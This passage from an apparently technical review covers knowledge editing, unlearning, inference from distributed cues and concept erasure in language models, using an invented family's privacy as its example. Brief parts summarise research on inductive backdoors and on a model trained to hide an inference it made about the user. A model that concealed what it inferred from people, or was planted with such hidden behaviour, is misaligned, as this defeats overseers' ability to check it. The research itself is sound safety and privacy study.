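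They tested ROME, MEMIT and MEND, which trains a helper network to produce the weight changes. Average accuracy was between 38% and 66%. Accuracy on subject aliasing was at least 86.8% in every setting, but logical generalization was much less reliable. After ROME edits to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, accuracy on logical generalization was 53.8% for random facts but 5.5% for popular subjects, which have more connected facts to update. The edits also damaged facts they should have left unchanged. In GPT-2, relation specificity averaged less than 40% for all three methods.

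Cohen and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method, which left the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt after the words "Imagine that". On a 7-billion-weight Llama model, this beat ROME by 29 points on average. The model could evidently work out many of the consequences when the new fact was in the prompt, so a lack of reasoning ability doesn't fully explain why the weight edits failed.

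MQuAKE tests longer chains of facts. One question asks which city is home to the headquarters of the company that employs WALL-E's creator. The original answer is Emeryville, because Andrew Stanton created WALL-E and works for Pixar, which is based there. Zhong and colleagues then edited two facts, changing the film's creator to James Watt, whose employer was the University of Glasgow, and the university's headquarters to Beijing. The edited model should answer Beijing.

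On 3,000 sets of questions like this one, GPT-J's accuracy was 40.5% before editing and 7.0% after MEMIT. Yet MEMIT had installed 96.2% of the new facts, and for 91.3% of the chains the edited model could recall every fact when asked about each one separately. Prompting the edited model to reason step by step raised its accuracy only to 11.8%. Zhong and colleagues also tested a system called MeLLo, which leaves the model unedited and keeps the new facts in a separate memory. It splits each question into steps and checks every intermediate answer against that memory. With GPT-J, MeLLo reached 38.9% when the memory held the edits for one chain, but 14.2% when it held the edits for all 3,000.

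### Giving the editor a list of related facts

More recent methods get better results largely by editing the implied facts as well. In *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched Wikidata for regularities, such as that a person's mother is usually their father's spouse. They used a language model to judge which generally hold, and kept about 180 rules. If an edit changed Ilan's father to Petr, their program would query the model for Petr's wife and then edit the model so that she was Ilan's mother.

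In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this raised MEMIT's score on logical generalization from 18.6% to 58.7%. To check whether the models had failed because they lacked the other facts they needed, Dong and colleagues kept only questions whose intermediate facts the model already had, and used a variant of MEMIT that better handles several edits to one subject. The score was 19.5% without the rules and 71.0% with them, so missing knowledge was not the main problem.

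Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, measured whether edits changed the related facts they should and left the others intact. On average across five editing methods on GPT-J, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly. But the edited model also gave wrong answers for 64.7% of the facts that it had answered correctly before and that should have stayed the same.

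Their method, JNO, plans the changes for a whole neighbourhood of facts together. For each fact $i$ that should change, with key $k_i$ and new object $o_i^*$, it looks for a value $v_i$ that minimises

$$\sum_i -\log P(o_i^* \mid v_i) + \alpha \sum_i (1+d_i)\lVert v_i - Wk_i \rVert^2 + \beta \sum_{i<j} s_{ij} \lVert v_i - v_j \rVert^2.$$

The first term makes each new answer likely. The second keeps each change small, especially when $d_i$ is high, which means that the fact's key resembles the key of a fact to be kept. The third draws the values of two facts together when their keys are close, as measured by $s_{ij}$, because one matrix can't easily turn nearly identical keys into very different values. If the planned values still don't produce the intended answers, JNO skips the edit. The table shows results for an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, where JNO skipped 3.7% of requests. "Composition"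 combines the two compositionality criteria.

| Method | Logical generalization | Composition | Subject aliasing | Relation specificity | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 58.3% | 38.9% | 61.1% | 43.5% | 37.6% |
| Best earlier method on each criterion | 63.1% | 49.3% | 68.5% | 58.7% | 49.7% |
| JNO | 72.1% | 58.2% | 73.3% | 72.4% | 63.8% |

JNO is a clear improvement, but it still fails on more than a quarter of the facts that follow by a rule. Huang and colleagues also gave every method they compared a list of the related facts in advance. MEMIT's 58.3% is almost the same as the 58.7% it reached with Dong and colleagues' rules, and about three times its score without them. The two tests differ in other ways, since Huang and colleagues made edits in successive batches of ten. Even so, most of MEMIT's gain since 2023 seems to come from specifying which other facts to change.

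### Close in logic, far apart in the model

Even without a list, some related facts do change correctly after an edit. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, looked for the reason in the weights. For a fact $x$ with question $q_x$ and answer $a_x$, the gradient $\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x)$ lists how strongly the probability of the answer depends on each weight. They measured how closely two facts are linked by the cosine between their gradients:

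$$\text{GradSim}(x,y) = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x),\ \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y)\big).$$

A cosine of 1 means that the same weight changes raise both probabilities, and 0 means that the two have nothing to do with each other. For a small step of size $\eta$ along the gradient of $x$, the effect on $y$ is approximately

$$\Delta P(a_y \mid q_y) \approx \eta\, \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_x \mid q_x) \cdot \nabla_\theta P_\theta(a_y \mid q_y).$$

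If the gradients are at right angles, the step leaves $y$ where it was, however obvious the logical connection.

Real edits are larger than this, and ROME doesn't simply follow the gradient. But across ROME and MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, Qin and colleagues found correlations of up to 0.85 between gradient similarity and how well a related fact updated. They found no significant correlation for facts that should have stayed the same, and they caution that they haven't shown gradient similarity causes the ripple effect.

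Gradient similarity helps explain some of these failures. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the statement and its negation were very similar, so the edit made "Syria" more likely in both. (The paper's abstract attributes this failure to low similarity, but its results show the opposite.) In Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English, the gradients for the same fact in the two languages had a similarity close to zero, and edits in one language rarely worked in the other.

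Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, studied the damage an edit does to other facts. Their measure, CLaRE, compares hidden states from a layer about a third of the way through the model, instead of gradients. They compared its scores with how much an edit shifted the model's output for an unedited fact, which doesn't test whether implied facts update correctly. Across three models and five editing methods, the rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.92, compared with 0.31 to 0.69 for gradient similarity. The correlations for CLaRE may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose pairs of facts that covered a wide range of shifts. Their layer-by-layer comparison also gives lower correlations for Llama 3, between 0.62 and 0.71.

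The shifts grew sharply once the similarity of two facts exceeded about 0.7. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen exceeded that threshold with 1,257 of the 11,427 facts in the study. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 different subjects, and 88% of its links joined facts about different subjects. High similarity makes damage more likely but not certain. An edit that changed Denmark's capital to London in GPT-2 XL hardly affected Stockholm as the capital of Sweden, although the two facts had a similarity of 0.88.

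Baser and colleagues suggest using these clusters to choose which facts to protect during an edit, though they haven't built this into an editing method. An operator could choose a retain set the same way. In Ilan's case, the set might include people with no connection to his family but whose names produce similar hidden states.

### From editing to forgetting

Edits fail to spread to related facts, but this does not show that deletions will also fail to spread. That conclusion needs three premises, and only one of them holds up reasonably well.

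One premise is that facts are linked in the weights in the same way whether a method raises a probability or lowers it. For small changes, this follows from the approximation above. Gradient ascent moves the weights against the gradient, so if it makes "Mara" less likely as the name of Ilan's mother, it also lowers the probability of other answers with similar gradients, but not of those with unrelated gradients. However, Qin and colleagues and Baser and colleagues measured only edits, and unlearning can involve many steps, over which the approximation may no longer hold.

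The argument also assumes that editing and forgetting concern the same related facts. Editing concerns the facts that follow from the changed one, while forgetting concerns those from which the target can be inferred. If Dana replaces Mara as Ilan's mother, a rule in RippleEdits makes Dana's children his siblings, and the benchmark would test whether the model has updated them. It doesn't test whether a user can still work out the old answer. An edited model could pass all six criteria and still name Tomas as Ilan's father and Mara as Tomas's wife. That might be correct after an edit, because Tomas could have had a child with Dana, but after a deletion it would leave intact one of the sets of facts that support the target.

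Consequences matter to some extent for forgetting. If the model no longer produces the name of Ilan's mother but still produces the fact that she taught chemistry, that fact is a clue to who she is. But even a method that handled every consequence perfectly would leave the supporting facts to deal with.

The third premise, that failure means the same thing for editing and deletion, is the weakest. If the edited model replies "unknown" when asked for the profession of Ilan's mother, the edit has failed, because the answer should be Dana's profession. After a deletion, the operator wants that reply. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 wrong answers that the Llama model gave after ROME edits. The model repeated the old answer in 20.5% of them and declined to answer in 45%, with replies such as "a mystery". The remaining 34.5% were wrong in some other way or unrelated to the question. If the goal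 had been forgetting, about four-fifths of these failures would have counted as successes.

That share is probably too generous, because the sample seems to include questions whose answers should have stayed the same. A model can't fail those by repeating the old answer. But the general problem also affects MQuAKE, where the score that dropped to 7.0% counts only correct new answers and doesn't show how often GPT-J still answered Emeryville.

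Scores from editing benchmarks therefore can't predict how often a deleted fact will survive in related answers. Deletions probably do often fail to spread, but editing research is weak evidence for this. Studies of unlearning itself provide better evidence. Choi and colleagues, for example, found that models lost far fewer answers to multi-hop questions than to direct ones.

Methods such as ChainEdit don't transfer easily to deletion either, because a deletion supplies no new answer to work from. When an edit makes Dana Ilan's mother, a program can look up Dana's children and update Ilan's siblings. After a deletion it has nobody to look up. The operator could treat a refusal as the new object, much as JensUn++ does. A rule that siblings have the same mother would then replace Noor's mother with a refusal too. That would block one way of inferring that Mara is Ilan's mother, but a program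 that kept applying rules this way could erase every connected fact, even though removing one fact from each supporting set would be enough.

### When the correct changes are undefined

All these tests assume that somebody can say which facts should change. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that this is often impossible. They point out that editing is a form of belief revision, and philosophers have never agreed on a general procedure for revising beliefs. Suppose a reliable source reports that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and it is unclear what probability an edited model should give to "American" when asked for Obama's nationality.

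Hase and colleagues add that denying a true fact usually causes this problem. If the British prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, they might live in many other places, and there is little reason to prefer any of them. Dong and colleagues found a similar ambiguity in family relations. If an edit makes two people siblings, and siblings have the same father, either person's father could be changed to match the other's. Their rules include both options, and the system's user chooses between them.

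A model that has forgotten who Ilan's mother is should have no information about whether she is Mara, rather than conclude that she is someone else. But it is unclear what probability the model should then give to Mara. If it still knows that Mara is married to Ilan's father, she is reasonably the most likely candidate, and how likely depends on how common the model takes stepmothers to be. Hase and colleagues make the same point about editing, that two rational agents can draw different conclusions from the same evidence because they started with different background beliefs. Judging whether a model's answer is reasonable therefore requires finding out what else it believes, and they knew of no earlier work on editing that had done this.

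Edits can fail to update related facts even when the right answers are known, so benchmarks that demand answers nobody can justify aren't the only reason edits fail. Hase and colleagues showed this by building an artificial world with 100,000 facts, in which a person's place of study affects their probable occupation. A statistical model calculates exactly how much each new fact should change the probabilities. The researchers trained a small language model on 204 million tokens of sentences about this world and then edited it. The edited model gave the new answer for every edited fact, but it was right about only 1% of the other facts whose most likely answer should have changed as a result. For example, a new place of study should have changed one woman's most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model didn't make the change.

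The model had only 83 million weights, and Hase and colleagues accept that a larger one might do better. But the experiment shows that an edit can leave dependent facts unchanged even when its consequences are well defined. Those consequences were well defined only because the researchers had decided in advance which facts depend on which. For Ilan's family, the operator would have to make those decisions, including how far to trust the rule that a father's wife is the mother of his children.

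## Facts spread over many weak cues

Even if the operator makes those decisions, removes the name of Ilan's mother and breaks both supporting sets, the training text may still contain dozens of small traces of the relationship. Mara moved to Ilan's birthplace a few months before he was born. She once wrote to a local paper about the primary school he attended. A charity thanked them both for running the same race. None of these implies that she is his mother, but someone who read enough of them would suspect it and might become nearly certain.

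Distributed evidence means many pieces of text that together reveal a fact none of them states. A collection $E$ is distributed evidence for a fact $h$ if the whole collection makes $h$ very probable while every small part of it leaves $h$ improbable:

$$P(h \mid E) \geq 1-\varepsilon, \qquad P(h \mid S) \leq \delta \ \text{ for every } S \subset E \text{ with } |S| \leq m.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small numbers, and $m$ is the largest number of pieces that still counts as a small part.

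A deduction from thirty premises could also meet this definition, if the first twenty-nine reveal nothing. But the operator could block that deduction by deleting any one premise, whereas deleting one of many weak cues only makes the conclusion slightly less probable.

### How weak cues add up

Bayes' rule gives the effect of each cue. In its odds form, for cues $e_1, \dots, e_n$ that are independent of one another both when $h$ is true and when it is false, the rule is

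$$\frac{P(h \mid e_1, \dots, e_n)}{P(\neg h \mid e_1, \dots, e_n)} = \frac{P(h)}{P(\neg h)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(e_i \mid h)}{P(e_i \mid \neg h)}.$$

The first factor on the right is the prior odds, the odds before any cue. Each further factor is the probability of a cue if $h$ is true divided by its probability if $h$ is false.

Suppose that Ilan's mother could be any of about a million women, so the prior odds that she is Mara are one to a million. Suppose also that thirty independent cues are each twice as likely if Mara is his mother as if she isn't. Together, the cues multiply the odds by about 1.07 billion.

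| Cues removed | Cues left | Odds that Mara is the mother | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 1,074 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 25 | 34 to 1 | 97.1% |
| 10 | 20 | 1.05 to 1 | 51.2% |
| 15 | 15 | 1 to 31 | 3.2% |
| 29 | 1 | 1 to 500,000 | 0.0002% |

Removing five cues barely lowers Mara's probability, and removing ten still leaves her as likely as all the other women combined. The operator has to find and remove half of the cues to bring her probability below 5%.

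The cues are hard to find because a single cue only raises the probability from one in a million to two in a million, so a test that examines sentences one at a time would flag nothing. Lowering the threshold enough to catch such a small change would also flag a huge amount of unrelated text, since thousands of women moved to that town or wrote to that paper. Keyword filtering doesn't help either, because the cues need not share a distinctive word.

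Real cues are rarely independent. The factor for each one then has to take into account the cues already counted:

$$\frac{P(e_i \mid h, e_1, \dots, e_{i-1})}{P(e_i \mid \neg h, e_1, \dots, e_{i-1})}.$$

If the thirty cues are ten reports that each appear in three places, the second and third copies of each report have a factor of 1. The odds then double only ten times, and the probability is about 0.1%. So correlated cues usually provide less evidence than the same number of independent cues. They are also harder to remove, because deleting one copy of a report removes no evidence while another copy remains.

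Dependence between cues can also make them stronger together than apart. If someone learns that two unknown digits, each 0 or 1, add up to 1, they still know nothing about the first digit. If they then learn the second digit, they can work out the first. If one text gave the sum and another gave the second digit, even a perfect test of each text alone would show that neither reveals anything about the first digit.

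Language models seem to add up evidence in roughly this way, at least when it is in the prompt. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, gave models up to 128 example answers typical of a certain personality, such as a psychopath's, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in character. They described the result after $N$ examples as

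$$\log \text{odds} = b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $b$ is the starting value, $\gamma$ is the strength of the evidence and $\alpha$ is a discount. If $\alpha$ were 0, every example would count equally, as independent cues do. A positive $\alpha$ makes later examples count for less, as correlated cues do. The probability stays low at first, then rises steeply and levels off. A fuller version of the formula, which also covers direct changes to the model's hidden states, made predictions that correlated at 0.98 with the behaviour of an 8-billion-weight Llama model.

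### Evidence from separate training documents

Combining evidence is harder for a model when the evidence appeared only in training, one document at a time. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran the founding experiment on this in *Connecting the Dots*. They were concerned that even if a developer deleted every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data, a model could infer the fact from the hints that remained.

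In inductive out-of-context reasoning, a model infers a hidden fact from many training examples and later uses it when none of those examples is in the prompt. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, Evans (2026) describes a deductive kind, in which a model combines a few facts to answer a multi-hop question without writing out the steps.

In the best-known task, Treutlein and colleagues replaced the name of a city with a code such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance or direction between this city and known cities. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances included some random error. They did this for five hidden cities, including Paris and Lagos, with 5,045 examples for each.

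The model never saw a question about the city's identity, but it named the right city 56% of the time on average when the researchers asked. It could also use the answer to choose a food that people eat in the city, giving the correct option a probability of 57% when the alternatives were foods from neighbouring countries. To check that the model wasn't simply guessing famous places, the researchers tested it with the wrong code names, and it gave the same answers less often.

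The table summarises all five tasks, with results for GPT-3.5.

| Task | Training examples | Hidden fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | Which city the code stands for | Correct city 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single flips of a named coin | How often it lands heads | Low accuracy, but models could partly separate 70% from 80% |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of a code-named function | The function's definition | Correct for most simple functions, weak on more complex ones |
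| Mixture of Functions | Inputs and outputs of one of two functions, with no names | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity Learning | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s are odd or even | Each hidden value | 80% probability for the correct value |

In the function task, models could also work out the input from an output, although all their examples went from input to output. They succeeded even with unusual functions such as $x + 883$, whose outputs they are unlikely to have memorised earlier.

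Treutlein and colleagues also gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the training examples in its prompt instead of training it on them, and didn't let it reason in writing. It essentially failed on the cities, coins and parity tasks. The fine-tuned models therefore probably learned the hidden fact during training, rather than recalling their examples when asked and working out the answer then.

The tasks differ in how weak their cues are. Two accurate distances leave only two possible points on the globe, and a third usually rules one out. Two input-output pairs are enough to determine a function such as $x + 14$ if it is known to be linear. These tasks show that models can combine separate documents, but solving them is close to deduction.

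The coin task fits the definition of distributed evidence much better. When deciding between 70% and 80% heads, a flip that lands heads multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by only 1.14, and one that lands tails multiplies them by 0.67. If the true figure is 80%, it takes about 27 flips on average to double the odds. Treutlein and colleagues calculated that a model needed at least 122 flips to tell the two coins apart with 90% confidence. They could tell which coin a model had trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models by comparing the probability that each model gave to 80%.

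The ability was unreliable. Results varied between training runs and with the wording of the question, especially for the mixture of functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both, although the two models may differ in more than size. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of the time were unlikely to manage this kind of inference in situations that matter for safety. Those models are now far behind the best ones, and the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggests that the conclusion may no longer hold.

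### Later experiments

A partial replication, *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025), explains how such learning might work. It repeated the city and function tasks on the 12-billion-weight version of Google's open model Gemma 3, using LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices. The model almost never passed the test of inference with these matrices in every layer, but it often passed with them in a single layer, perhaps because it could no longer simply memorise the training examples.

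Wang and colleagues then found that, at nearly every word, the added matrices added a vector in almost the same direction to the model's hidden state. In the city task, training only such a vector and adding it whenever the code name appeared worked at least as well as LoRA. The researchers suggest that the original model already represents Tokyo, for example, and that training finds a vector that makes the code name lead to that representation.

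If that is right, this kind of inference should be easiest when the answer is something the model has already learned well. An unfamiliar fact, such as a technical step that appears nowhere in the training data, would presumably be harder to infer. An operator also can't remove the inference by looking for one known direction, because repeated training runs on the same function produced quite different vectors. Those vectors had little in common with the difference between the code name and the real name.

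The cues in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025) are closer to Ilan's case. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on harmless details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as his taste in music. No single detail identified him, but the model came to answer as Hitler, even on subjects the details didn't cover. A filter that looked for dangerous sentences would have passed every detail. The experiment adds to the earlier ones by showing that a model can change its behaviour to match an identity it has inferred.

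Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, put up to 32 such details from the life of a historical figure, such as Charles Darwin, in the prompt of a 70-billion-weight Llama model. The more details the prompt included, the more often the model took on the person's identity. The researchers also used a probe, a simple classifier that reads from the model's hidden states whether it treats a statement as true. False statements that the person would have believed scored closer to "true" than false statements the person would have rejected. Details mixed from different people did not have this effect.

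Sturgeon and colleagues found that the model's internal representation of what is true changed little, and they describe this sort of role-play as shallow. That is less important for forgetting, because Ilan loses his privacy if a model can name his mother from a set of cues, whether or not the model represents the answer as true.

A model can also infer something without revealing it when asked. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) trained a model that had to infer the user's gender from its training examples, and added other examples to stop it from disclosing the inference. The paper notes that the same set-up would work for a user's age or occupation. Failure on a direct question is therefore weak evidence that the model hasn't made the inference.

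*Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) examined a model trained on a set of fictitious authors without the part that other models were supposed to forget. A considerable share of its answers about the missing part still contained the correct information. The paper suggests that the model inferred it from similar examples in the rest of the set. Some answers may be little more than good guesses, but removing every listed example had not made the facts unpredictable.

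*ShadowBench* (2026) tested models that had unlearned real people with NPO and a penalty for changing other behaviour. With famous people, the models wrote the forgotten name in their reasoning more than 74% of the time and used it to get from one attribute to another. With little-known people, they never produced the name but still answered 60% to 90% of the questions that linked their attributes. The second result is more worrying for a private person, because if a model still connects Mara's town, job and school, a user can recognise her from the description even if the model never names her.

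### Thin evidence in ordinary text

All the fine-tuning experiments share a weakness, which is that the researchers wrote the training data so that nearly every example was relevant to the hidden fact. Thirty 20-token sentences about Mara would make up less than a billionth of a trillion-token training collection. Treutlein and colleagues accept that irrelevant documents could make the inference harder in ordinary training, but add that ordinary text is also more varied than their examples, which could make it easier.

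The best support for the first possibility comes from experiments on facts that the training text states outright. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies with web text and trained models from scratch. When biographies made up less than a critical share of the text, the models memorised almost none of them. In one run, biographies made up 20% of the text and a model with 70 million weights was trained on each one about 3,000 times, but its accuracy stayed near zero.

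Gu and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity. A model does best by storing the information that most improves its predictions relative to the space it takes up, and below the threshold the biographies improve them too little to justify the space. If a model can fail to learn facts it has read thousands of times, it seems unlikely to work out who Ilan's mother is from thirty hints.

However, the threshold falls as models grow, and the largest model in the study had 6.9 billion weights, far fewer than leading models have. The invented biographies were also unusually hard to compress, because the researchers chose every birthplace and employer at random. Storing a hidden fact can be a good use of a model's capacity if the fact helps predict many documents, as when learning that City 50337 is Paris improves the prediction of thousands of distances. By the same argument, a model would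 gain little by storing the fact that Mara is Ilan's mother, which would slightly improve the prediction of thirty sentences.

There is direct evidence that ordinary text can teach a model something through indirect cues, but it concerns grammar. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, trained small models on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and studied 15 grammatical patterns. For each pattern, they set aside the sentences that contained it and looked for other sentences that had helped the model learn it. They used influence functions, which estimate how a measured ability $f$ would change if the model had trained without sentence $i$:

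$$f(\hat\theta_{-i}) - f(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\, q^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

Here $N$ is the number of training sentences, $g_i$ is the gradient for sentence $i$, $q$ is the gradient for the ability, and $H$ describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. A sentence has a large influence when $g_i$ and $q$ align after the correction for curvature.

Dai and colleagues removed the 60,000 most influential indirect sentences for each pattern, about 2.5% of the text, and trained new models. For all 15 patterns and in all five models, this lowered accuracy on the pattern more than removing similar sentences at random. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences that shared the most words with the test questions lowered accuracy less, so a search for matching words would have missed much of the evidence.

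The comparison with Ilan is still distant, because grammatical patterns leave traces in a huge number of sentences. Together with the capacity argument, it suggests that the risk of a model reconstructing a deleted fact depends on how much text bears on that fact. A model may well reconstruct a deleted step in a laboratory procedure if thousands of papers describe the steps around it, but it probably won't work out an obscure family relationship during training.

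That should reassure Ilan only a little, because the inference can also be made after training. If the model has learned some of the cues as separate facts, a user can ask for them one by one and combine them, or have the model combine them in writing. The influence method might help an operator find such cues, by treating the model's confidence that Mara is Ilan's mother as the ability to measure. But Dai and colleagues tested the method on grammar, in models with only 67 million weights.

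### Quasi-identifiers and coarser details

People who publish medical records met this problem long before language models existed. Their data could still identify patients after names and addresses were removed, though they often assumed it was anonymous. Sweeney (2000) showed why in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*. She defined a quasi-identifier as a set of details that together identify one person, or narrow the possibilities to very few, although none of them is a name or an address.

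Sweeney's best-known example combines date of birth, gender and five-digit postal code. For twenty dollars she bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, which gave all three details with each voter's name. Hospital records often included the same details without the name, so anyone could use the list to match names to records. Cambridge had 54,805 voters, and a century of birth dates, two genders and five postal codes allow 365,000 combinations, so most voters could have a unique one. Sweeney found that 12% of voters on the list had a unique date of birth, and 29% had a unique combination of date of birth and gender.

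The arithmetic is the same as in Mara's case. Learning someone's gender only doubles the odds, but learning their date of birth multiplies them by thousands, so three details can be enough where Mara's case needed dozens.

One remedy is to make the details less precise. Sweeney used census figures to estimate how many people in the United States were probably unique as the location became less exact.

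| Details released | Share of people probably unique |
|---|---|
| Date of birth, gender, postal code | 87% |
| Date of birth, gender, town or city | 53% |
| Date of birth, gender, county | 18% |

A common target for this kind of coarsening is k-anonymity, which requires every record to share its quasi-identifiers with at least $k-1$ others. Coarsening one detail isn't always enough. In data monitored for signs of bioterrorism, Sweeney found that replacing ages with ranges, however wide, could not prevent re-identification.

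An operator could edit training text in a similar way before training a model. "Mara moved to the town in March 1987" might become "Mara moved to the region in the 1980s". In the example with thirty cues, suppose that such edits reduce the factor by which each cue multiplies the odds from 2 to 1.5. Together, the cues then multiply the odds by about 192,000, and the probability that Mara is Ilan's mother falls from 99.9% to 16%. Weakening every cue this much lowers the probability about as much as deleting 12 or 13 of them, but each text keeps most of its content.

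The closest unlearning method is probably Eldan and Russinovich's dictionary of ordinary replacements for Harry Potter terms, which was not enough on its own.

The main obstacle is that text has no columns. A data holder can coarsen every birth date in a table with one command, but in free text a useful cue might be a street name, a turn of phrase or a mention of a race. Even for tables, *Lowering the cost of anonymization* points out that no universal rule determines which details are quasi-identifiers, because that depends on what an attacker already knows. K-anonymity is also hard to apply to text, because someone would have to check that each description fits at least $k$ people. Coarsening has to happen before training, so it can't help with a model that has already learned the exact details.

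If the operator can't tell which details are cues, the safe course is to make everything written about Mara less specific, including her chemistry teaching and her letters to the paper. The target then expands from one fact about her to nearly everything that distinguishes her from other people.

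## Concepts as targets

If nearly everything written about Mara could be a clue, the operator may prefer to target Mara herself. Concept erasure means removing a whole topic or attribute from a model, usually by changing its internal representations. The operator names a subject, such as a person, a series of novels or a field of research, instead of listing everything the model should forget about it.

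Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, acknowledge that a concept is hard to define precisely, and methods define it in different ways. Some count every fact triple that includes the concept's name. Some use whatever text a classifier, or the model itself, would assign to the topic. Others look for a direction or feature inside the model that represents the concept. Two facts about the invented family show how these definitions can differ. "Ilan's mother taught chemistry" is about Mara, but a definition based on her name would leave it out. The same definition would include "Mara is Tomas's wife", although that fact is just as much about Tomas.

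### A concept as a neighbourhood of facts

*Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* defines a concept as all the triples in which an entity $e$ is the subject or the object:

$$U(e) = \{(s, r, o) : s = e \ \text{ or } \ o = e\}.$$

A model has forgotten the concept if its answers never add a triple from $U(e)$ that the prompt didn't already contain. Nobody can check this for every prompt, so the paper tests only whether the model can still give the name from the attributes or the attributes from the name.

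The method gets its triples by prompting the model for facts about the target and keeping those that the original model confirms. It then trains the model to make each attribute less likely after the target's name. It repeats the prompt in every round of training, so it can find facts that the model still produces. It also lowers the probability of whole passages that the original model generated about the target.

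The researchers used this to remove 30 real people, one at a time, from two models. The table shows how many of the originally correct answers remained. In these results, the new approach uses NPO as its underlying method.

| Model and method | Target's name | Target's attributes | Other people's names | Other people's attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, gradient ascent on encyclopedia text | 0% | 0% | 9.3% | 12.4% |
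| Mistral-7B, own triples and passages | 0% | 0% | 68.9% | 84.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent on encyclopedia text | 0% | 0% | 11.6% | 20.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, own triples and passages | 0% | 0% | 50.9% | 76.8% |

The new method is far more selective, although Llama still lost about half of the names that it should have kept.

The generated triples included only 38% of the tested facts that Mistral knew about a target and 43% of those that Llama knew, yet the models forgot all the tested facts. Training on the passages probably explains much of this, because Mistral could still supply the target's name 80% of the time after training on triples alone. When the researchers specified which relations to ask about, the triples covered almost 90% of the facts. Forgetting was already complete, so the longer list helped mainly by reducing damage to other knowledge. With gradient ascent as the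 underlying method, Llama kept 67% of other people's names, up from 49%.

Under this definition, "Mara is Tomas's wife" belongs to both Mara's neighbourhood and Tomas's, since every triple has two ends. Erasing Mara removes three of the five family facts, including one about Tomas's marriage. Whether "Ilan's mother taught chemistry" belongs to Mara's neighbourhood depends on the program that extracts triples from text. If the program doesn't identify Ilan's mother as Mara, it will record the fact under "Ilan's mother" instead. The definition also leaves out knowledge that isn't in the form of triples, such as how to carry out a procedure.

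### Using the model's own judgement

A model can often recognise what a text is about without seeing a particular name. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) uses this ability to define the target. Its method, ELM, gives the model the same text after two introductions. One, $c_-$, says that an expert on the unwanted topic wrote the text, and the other, $c_+$, says that a novice did. If a word is much more likely after the expert introduction, the model evidently associates it with expertise in the topic.

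ELM then trains the model towards

$$P_{\text{erased}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \left( \frac{P(x_t \mid c_+, x_{<t})}{P(x_t \mid c_-, x_{<t})} \right)^{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. Suppose that the model gives "Mara" a probability of 50% as the name of Ilan's mother, 60% when it writes as an expert on Mara, and 5% when it writes as a novice. With $\eta = 1$, the method divides the original probability by 12, which leaves about 4% before rescaling. Words that a novice would be more likely to write gain probability, so the model has something else to say.

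Gandikota and colleagues tested ELM on the hazardous-knowledge questions of the WMDP benchmark. ELM lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's accuracy on the biology questions from 71.3% to 32.2%, while RMU lowered it to 46.2%. With ELM, the model's score on a broad test of academic subjects fell only slightly, from 63.7% to 61.6%. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, biology accuracy dropped from 82.7% to 33.1%. Only the smaller models needed extra training to keep their text fluent. The researchers suggest that larger models distinguish the topic more precisely.

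ELM could cover "Ilan's mother taught chemistry" if the model connects the description with Mara. Whether it covers facts she shares with Tomas is a matter of degree. An expert on either of them would know about their marriage, and the formula doesn't determine which person that fact belongs to.

ELM also needs more than the name of a topic. For biology, the researchers supplied 5,000 training extracts of up to 700 characters, along with a retain set. ELM uses the model's own evaluations to determine how its predictions should change, and the extracts to determine where.

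### Linear concept erasure

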